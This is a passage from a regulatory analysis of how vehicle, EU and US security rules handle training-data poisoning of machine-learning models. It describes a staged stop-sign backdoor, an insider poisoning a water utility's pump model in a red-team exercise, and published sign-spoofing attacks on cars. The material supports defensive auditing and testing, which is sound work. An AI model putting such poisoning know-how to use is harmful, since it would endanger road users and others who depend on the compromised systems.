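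The authority can confirm that the map check exists by testing a vehicle itself. But the second reviewer works in an office, and no vehicle test will show whether that person examines the images properly, so the authority depends on documents and interviews for this part of the repair.

### No patch for a learned behaviour

Under Regulation 155, manufacturers are expected to deal with serious weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe". The "SHOP" flaw has no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers have to find the staged images, remove them, retrain the model and test it again. Dede and colleagues rate the recovery effort as high, partly because detecting the bad update could take some time.

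Going back to an earlier model is faster, but the manufacturer has to know which version predates the attack. A well-protected car may also block older versions, because the regulation's threat list includes attackers who install outdated software. The manufacturer could get around this by releasing the old weights as a new, signed version. Until the flaw is removed from the model, the map check protects most junctions.

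### Retraining after approval

Regulation 155 requires a vehicle type to be tested before approval, but the "SHOP" images arrive after the cars are on the road. The CSMS still applies then. The manufacturer must also notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance or the required documents. The authority can accept the change or ask for further assessment and tests.

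The regulation doesn't specify whether new weights count as such a change. The "SHOP" finding weakens any argument by a manufacturer that routine retraining leaves all its security measures in place, because the attack gets into the car through that retraining. A paper on AI in regulated vehicle systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation and assessment and a controlled release under Regulation 156, the UN's rules on software updates.

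Dede and colleagues likewise want manufacturers to assess the security of every model update, because a single test during development soon becomes outdated. The invented manufacturer would therefore add altered stop signs, with varied lettering, to the tests that each new model must pass.

### Suppliers who hold the data

The invented manufacturer runs its own review queue, but a carmaker may buy a camera with a built-in sign-recognition model. The supplier then has the images, the labels and the training code. If it trains one model on reports from several brands, as it may, signs staged for one brand's cars could also affect another brand's cars.

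The Vehicle Certification Agency points out that only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so the manufacturer has to pass security requirements on to suppliers. The agency refers to contracts and to the part of ISO/SAE 21434 that divides responsibilities between companies. Dede and colleagues recommend an AI security policy for the whole supply chain. For the "SHOP" finding, the contract would have to specify who checks reports from the road, whether the manufacturer's red team may attack a copy of the supplier's pipeline, and who pays for unplanned retraining.

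The supplier may refuse to share its data with a customer that also buys from its competitors. Regulation 155 allows a partial solution, because suppliers can give the authority confidential information for its checks. But the authority would then know more about the model than the carmaker, which has to treat the risk.

### A failure rate in a pass-or-fail audit

When a tester tries to install an unsigned update, the car either accepts or rejects it. The map check produces a failure rate instead. The manufacturer can turn this rate into a pass or a fail by setting the limit and the number of trials in advance, but good cars may then fail the check.

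In a test of 400 approaches, a car must not fail even once, because one failure would raise the upper limit of the interval to 1.4%. Even a car with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the maximum allowed, would fail this test about 55% of the time. A test of 1,000 approaches could allow three failures, and the same car would pass about 86% of the time. A car with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only about 1% of the time. The longer test therefore passes more good cars without making it easier for bad ones to pass, but few companies will want to run 1,000 approaches to a junction for every new model.

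Most of these approaches would probably take place in a simulator, so the result depends on how realistically it shows a sticker in rain or low sun. The approaches also have to vary, since a thousand at the same junction in the same weather reveal much less than a thousand in different conditions.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the 2026 rules on automated driving

Safety engineers are more used to working with rates than security auditors are. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. Its scope statement doesn't mention attacks, but one chapter covers the life cycle of datasets, from requirements and safety analysis to maintenance. Other sections cover quantitative targets and retraining, revalidation and renewed approval. A manufacturer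 that keeps good records of its datasets for safety reasons will find it easier to trace staged images.

Safety and security engineers may still rank the "SHOP" finding very differently. Stop signs altered this way are extremely rare in ordinary traffic, so an analysis based on how often cars encounter them would give the problem a low priority, but an attacker can create one at a chosen junction. The manufacturer should therefore link the entries in its safety and security records so that neither team closes the issue based only on its own rating.

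New UN rules may also give statistical evidence a clearer role. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Countries have six months from 30 July to object to the new UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

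The rules apply to systems that drive by themselves in at least some situations, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They do not cover driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UN News (2026) adds that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria.

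A safety case can include a failure rate and its uncertainty more easily than a checklist can. The "SHOP" finding would also challenge one of the safety case's assumptions, because a low error rate on stop signs is weak evidence of safety if outsiders can influence the training data. The comparison with a human driver sets a demanding standard here, since a careful driver would stop at a red octagon with one wrong letter. But the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the parallel global technical regulation doesn't rely on explicit performance figures, so an authority would still have to judge whether failing in 1% of approaches is acceptable.

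Approval authorities are not well prepared to make such judgements. When Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in vehicles, they argued that these authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). A year later, Sweden's representative was still asking for clarity on how authorities should assess AI.

The group has begun to fill the gap in the threat list. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, its draft catalogue of April 2026 contains 23 risks, including data poisoning, and refers to ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks for managing them. According to another draft from the same month, existing rules may need a review to cover the testing and updating of AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the June 2026 version, which draws on Regulations 155 and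 156 for examples of good practice. The formal document is due in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It would give auditors a reason to ask about poisoning, but a reference document doesn't add to the threats that manufacturers are legally required to consider.

### Published tests on vehicles

Dede and colleagues collected attacks on real cars, all of which targeted models that had already been trained. In one, researchers used black tape to lengthen the middle line of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85. In another, a drone projected a false traffic sign, which the driver-assistance system Mobileye treated as real. In a third, the security laboratory of the Chinese company Tencent switched on a Tesla's wipers by showing patterns on a screen in front of the car.

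It is unclear whether any manufacturer or test body has published the results of a poisoning test on a production vehicle. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to give authorities their test results but protects trade secrets, so manufacturers could have run such tests without publishing them. Some suppliers and test bodies are working on what auditors should ask. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) brought together staff from the supplier ZF, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik.

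Dede and colleagues suggested red teaming and penetration tests that account for AI weaknesses. They wanted experts in vehicles, machine learning and security to work together on designing and deploying AI systems. They also called for emergency drills with senior managers, because many people take security seriously only after an incident. A drill based on the "SHOP" finding could begin with a report that one car failed to stop, then measure how long the company takes to suspect its own training data.

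## What the European draft standard and US federal controls ask for

UN Regulation 155 leaves carmakers to identify the risk of training-data poisoning themselves. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning and model poisoning in its text. In the United States, NIST is extending SP 800-53, federal agencies' existing catalogue of security safeguards, to AI systems. The European and US rules both build on security management that an organisation should already have. This avoids duplicate work, but the existing security tests and the new AI tests can easily both leave out a whole-system exercise.

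### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants. Paragraph 5 requires these systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The duty falls on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

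The paragraph then lists the attacks that a provider's technical measures must address "where appropriate": data poisoning, model poisoning, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The measures should "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, points out that the duty is partly a matter of proportion, since the measures must suit the risks and circumstances. A provider could therefore argue that an elaborate poisoning test is excessive for a small system that it trains entirely on its own data.

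The duty to test comes from Article 9, on risk management, while Article 15(5) doesn't mention red teams or any other kind of test. Article 9 requires tests before a system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. An attack success rate fits that rule well. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose models.

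The phrase "unauthorised third parties" could cause arguments about whether it covers insiders. The water utility's red team imitated a contractor's employee who had a valid upload account, and a narrow reading would treat this person as authorised. A more sensible reading is that permission to upload recordings doesn't include permission to mislabel them. A provider can avoid the argument by naming insiders in its list of threats.

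### Which systems the duty covers, and from when

Few of the systems that red teams have attacked in public experiments would clearly fall under Article 15. The Act exempts purely military systems and applies to cars mainly through vehicle law. It treats credit scoring as high-risk but not financial fraud detection, so Article 15 probably doesn't cover the invented bank's model either.

The utility's pump model is a borderline case. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to narrow the meaning of "safety component", which no longer covers AI that only optimises performance, improves efficiency or automates tasks and has no bearing on safety. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. The pump model is probably high-risk if a broken pump could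 leave a hospital without water, but probably not if a broken pump means only an expensive repair. A red-team exercise can help the utility decide, because the team has to trace what happens after a missed inspection.

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

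A provider that has put one unit of a type and model into service before the relevant deadline can also keep supplying that type without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council do not explain in the recital on this point whether retraining on new data counts as a design change. A provider could claim that monthly retraining leaves the design unchanged, and its system might then stay exempt for years while outsiders continued to supply its training data.

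### From circumstances to tests

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European bodies write at the European Commission's request. Its use is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal has listed the standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to have met the matching duties. The candidate for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, the CEN-CENELEC draft of May 2026.

The draft arranges the work as a chain of steps. The table applies these steps to the utility, with illustrative entries.

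| Step | The utility's entry |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Monthly retraining; a contractor supplies recordings and labels |
| Vulnerabilities | The filter misses some poisoned recordings; nobody checks the labels |
| Threats | A dishonest employee of the contractor plants a backdoor |
| Risks | A failing pump misses its inspection |
| Measures | Safeguards that prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control the attack |
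| Tests | Poisoned batches sent through a copy of the pipeline |
| Documentation | Each decision, with its evidence |

The draft standard sorts measures into five groups, one for each verb in the law: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The utility could prevent the attack by having its own staff label the bearings. A better filter would detect it. The utility might respond to an alarm by blocking the account and postponing the next retraining, and engineers would resolve the problem by removing the bad recordings and training a clean model. CEN-CENELEC define a "control" narrowly, as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. The fixed vibration alarm is a control in this sense because it protects the pump even if the model is poisoned. NIST uses the word for any safeguard, so a team using both documents should first agree on what it means.

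The draft is also inconsistent about model poisoning. Its scope repeats the wording of the Act, which mentions only pre-trained components, but its definition also includes tampering with the model's parameters, its architecture or the training process. A test plan should follow the definition, since an attacker who can edit the training script doesn't need to tamper with a downloaded model.

CEN-CENELEC accept that some techniques are immature. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This exception is realistic for backdoor detection, given the error rates in blind tests, but it also gives providers an easy excuse for not using a technique. A justification would be more convincing if it included a red-team result showing that the substitute stopped an attack.

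### The testing clauses and the state of the draft

The draft's introduction, most of its definitions and its table of contents are free to read, but the requirements are in the paid text, which the German standards body DIN sells from €149.80. The chapter on testing has separate clauses for "Poisoning resistance testing" and "Composite and red-team testing", and others on life-cycle triggers, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. The headings alone don't show whether a red-team exercise is compulsory, who must carry it out, or whether "composite" means several AI attacks together or an AI attack combined with an ordinary break-in.

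The draft may still change. It went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and the German comment period ended on 15 July. The catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as in development. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

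To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional shortcut for delayed AI standards. If the response to the comment period is positive, they can publish a draft without a final vote, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. An objection made in July to a weak poisoning test might not be addressed until the second edition. The shortcut isn't automatic, though, since the catalogue entry for the quality-management standard records a formal vote.

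### What the split does to a whole-system exercise

The draft leaves conventional security to other standards, but the boundary is hard to draw. Its own definitions include malicious code hidden in a model file, which any malware analyst would recognise, and weaknesses in the environment where the system operates. A package like the hijacked LiteLLM releases, which steals passwords without altering a model, would presumably fall under the conventional standards.

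Suppose the utility commissions two tests along this line. A network tester examines the contractor's account and reports that 80% of uploaded batches reach the training store. A machine-learning tester starts with poison already in the store and reports that it survives the filter and fools the model in 45% of cases (0.5 × 0.9). Neither tester examines the vibration alarm or the planner, which together fail to stop the attack 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6).

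Multiplying these three figures gives the 15% that the utility's red team calculated, but the result is valid only if all the tests used the same attack. It would be meaningless if the network tester uploaded harmless files and the machine-learning tester used recordings that the contractor's account could not have delivered.

A provider can fix this without waiting for the standard. It can write one attack scenario before it commissions any test, give both testers the same poisoned recordings, and assign someone to the stages that neither tester covers. The draft doesn't create its own risk management system, so its results are meant to feed into the provider's overall process for AI risks. A companion draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers that process, which is a natural place to put the combined figure.

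The Digital Omnibus also lets high-risk systems comply through a conventional security law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under that law and fulfils its conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 in so far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements, according to the European Parliament and Council. A declaration that ignores poisoning shouldn't be enough, but a regulator would have to read it closely to notice the omission.

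Suppliers are another weak point for a whole-system test. The amended Act helps by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies models, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the technical access the provider needs to comply, so the utility could use it to get permission to test the contractor's upload route. The rule exempts free and open-source tools, so the utility couldn't demand the same cooperation from the maintainers of a free software package.

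### Who should test: ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090

ETSI, another official European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI in its standard EN 304 223. The standard is more explicit than the Act about who does the testing. Developers must test models and systems in a security assessment before releasing them. The operator (the organisation that deploys the system) must test again before deployment, with the developer's support. For security testing, both should use independent testers with skills relevant to the system, and developers should share their findings with operators.

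The standard requires testing ("must") but only recommends ("should") that the testers be independent. The utility is both developer and operator, so its engineers could in principle run both tests on a filter they wrote.

Because a developer may discover poisoning only after training, if at all, EN 304 223 also requires developers to document where they obtained public training data. If a researcher later reports that a website served poisoned pages, the developer can use this record to check whether any of them went into its models, though the record won't stop an attack.

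ISO/IEC 27090 is a planned international guide to security threats against AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC adapted a definition of data poisoning from it. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so a red team can use it to choose attacks, but an auditor can't require a company to follow it.

### The US catalogue: SP 800-53

SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements (additions that make a control stricter). Federal agencies must use it for most of their systems, and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. An agency first rates each system as low, moderate or high, according to how much harm a security failure could do. A companion document, SP 800-53B, lists the baseline set of controls for each rating. The agency then adds or removes controls to suit the system.

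Six entries matter most for a red-team exercise.

| Control or enhancement | What it requires | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| CA-8, penetration testing | The organisation tests systems it selects, as often as it decides | High |
| CA-8(1), independent testers | An independent person or team does the testing | High |
| CA-8(2), red-team exercises | The organisation simulates adversaries' attempts to compromise its systems, under rules of engagement | None |
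| SA-11, developer testing | The developer tests to a plan, keeps evidence and corrects flaws | Moderate, high |
| SA-11(5), developer penetration testing | The developer attacks its own product, to an agreed depth | None |
| CA-5, plan of action and milestones | The organisation records planned repairs and keeps the record up to date | Low, moderate, high |

An agency can therefore satisfy even the high baseline without running a red-team exercise. The moderate baseline requires neither a red-team exercise nor a penetration test, though the agency can add either requirement itself. Every agency must keep a plan of repairs, so the requirements for handling findings are stricter than those for testing.

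The plan of action lists the task, the resources it needs, and its milestones with their dates. The utility's entry could state that one contractor's account supplies both recordings and labels without a second check. The milestones would be a new filter in the copy of the pipeline by March and a retest in April in which none of 35 poisoned batches gets through. By the Wilson interval, that result would put the true rate at which poisoned batches get through at no more than about 10%. A milestone such as "improve data security" would be easier to meet, but meeting it would prove very little.

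None of these six controls excludes AI. CA-8 lets the organisation choose what to test, so the utility could name the training store, the filter and the model store. A tester with a networking background may still leave them out unless asked to include them, which is a good reason to write additional guidance.

### The AI overlays

An overlay is a selection of controls adapted to a particular kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of its first AI overlay, which is for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI. The outline starts from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, matches attacks to controls, and adds advice on applying each control to AI.

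One of its two use cases closely resembles the water utility. A model analyses sensor data to predict failures, orders maintenance work automatically, and learns from the maintenance that turned out to be necessary. In the other, a model screens job applications, and the employer updates it after interviews and hires. Any stranger can submit a job application, but the employer decides whether the candidate was a success. The utility's contractor provides both the recording and its label, so a dishonest employee there has more control over what the model learns than a job applicant does.

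The outline divides an AI system's life into model training, deployment and maintenance, and marks some controls as continuous. Data collection is not a separate stage, although poisoning often begins there. Some of the proposed controls still cover it, including provenance (a record of where something came from) and restricting inputs to trusted sources. The outline also advises least privilege, the rule that users and programs get only the access they need, and suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline and accounts limited to specific datasets. This is directly useful against poisoning, because a hijacked software package running under such an account might be able to read the recordings but not change the labels.

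NIST assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has implemented the moderate baseline, though it invited comments on this assumption. The outline repeats some baseline controls, such as least privilege, to add advice on AI. It omits the plan of action, which the baseline already requires. Penetration testing (CA-8) isn't in the moderate baseline, but NIST proposes to include it, along with SA-11(5), the developer's own penetration test. If NIST keeps these proposals, an agency that applies the overlay would have to run penetration tests on its moderate-rated maintenance model, though the baseline doesn't require them for its moderate-rated payroll system.

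The outline names 59 controls and enhancements, including automatic voltage control for power equipment, but not the red-team enhancement, CA-8(2). NIST calls the list incomplete and asked reviewers to point out gaps, so the omission may not be deliberate. The omission still matters for attacks on training, because a penetration test could end once the tester can write to the training store, before anyone checks whether altered data would affect a pump.

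A baseline also describes controls that an organisation has put in place, but those controls may not work. If the utility has a documented filter but switched it off during a busy month, an overlay built on it won't help. A whole-system exercise should therefore test some of the safeguards that the overlay depends on, starting with those on the attack path.

The outline is the first part of a series of five documents: an overview and overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The developer overlay, which is likely to be the most useful on training, is fourth in the planned order. NIST intended to release drafts of the first two documents by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if resources allow. But the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no draft later than the January outline when NIST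 updated it on 20 October.

That update renamed the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) the Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The planned use cases are the same, so "predictive SI" still includes, for example, a model that predicts worn bearings. The change could confuse readers of SP 800-53, where "SI" has long been the prefix for controls on system and information integrity.

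### The two rulebooks side by side

The European rules focus on what providers of a particular kind of AI system must achieve. The American catalogue covers an organisation's information systems in general and extends that coverage to AI.

| | EU: AI Act and draft standard | US: SP 800-53 and overlay outline |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI-specific attacks on high-risk systems; conventional security elsewhere | Conventional and AI risks in one catalogue |
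| Tester | The provider is responsible; EN 304 223 recommends independent testers | The organisation or the developer; independence required only in the high baseline |
| Timing | Before the system goes on the market, and during development as appropriate | As often as the organisation decides |
| Destination of findings | The provider's risk management and technical documentation | The plan of action and milestones |
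| Status in early December 2026 | Duties postponed, standard in draft | Catalogue in force, overlays unfinished |

The US controls are more convenient for an exercise that begins with a stolen password and ends with a wrong prediction, because the same catalogue covers both. The European rules are better at making sure that someone considers poisoning at all, because the law names it.

The outline suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, at regular intervals, and after significant changes to the model or pipeline. Neither the European draft nor the US controls settle whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change, so a utility that retrains every month on new recordings has to decide for itself. Running a full exercise every month would be excessive. A reasonable compromise is to repeat a small set of poisoning tests after every retraining and reserve the full exercise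 for a new data source, supplier or filter.

Who reads the findings depends on where they are recorded. Before a system may operate in a federal agency, a senior official sees the plan of action and accepts the remaining risk. Under the AI Act, providers assess most systems on the high-risk list themselves. The utility would record its tests in the technical documentation, which an authority can ask to see, but no outsider has to look at them before the model goes into use. Carmakers have less freedom because an approval authority examines their documents first.

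### One management system or two

An organisation that takes poisoning seriously has to decide who is responsible for the results. It can add AI to its existing information security management system, usually based on ISO/IEC 27001, or set up a separate AI management system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. It covers the responsible development and use of AI in general, including its effects on individuals and society, and its controls also cover the quality and origin of data.

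NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues for building on existing security practices and describes the security of AI systems as closely intertwined with that of the infrastructure they run on. Many organisations already have people who choose, check and report on controls, and the methods for AI are similar to those for other software. The utility's attack supports this argument. The repairs include an account restriction, a data filter and an alarm setting, and a security team that already tracks account restrictions can track the other two. With a single risk register, anyone who closes the password problem will see that it leads to the training data.

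One reason for a separate AI management system is that it makes someone responsible for problems that have no attacker, such as gaps in the training data. A security team may turn these problems away because there was no attack. Security staff may also lack the authority to delay a retraining or reject a dataset, and they may not know enough to tell a poisoned model from a poor one. A company whose main product is AI models can probably justify a dedicated team with its own budget.

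A separate system has drawbacks too. Two departments may rate the same finding differently, or each may assume the other is handling it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could also reassure customers more than it should. It shows that an organisation has processes for managing AI, but even with excellent processes, its model can still have a backdoor.

An organisation can meet both ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 with one register, one internal audit programme and one procedure for correcting faults, because ISO gives its management standards a common structure. The European draft evidently allows for both, since its annex of recommended organisational controls has separate headings for an AI management system and for including AI in information security management.

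The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is the purpose of EN 18286, the harmonised standard published in October 2026. A utility with all three could have three entries for one poisoned batch. The law doesn't require this duplication from companies that already manage risk under other EU product rules. According to the European Parliament and Council, they can, when appropriate, assess AI-specific risks within their existing risk and quality management systems. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do this.

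The integrated approach is the better default for attacks on training, as long as someone with authority over the data takes part. The utility could keep its finding in the security register and name the head of maintenance data as the finding's owner, since that person can stop a retraining. The AI and quality auditors would then read the same entry and retest results instead of asking for their own versions.
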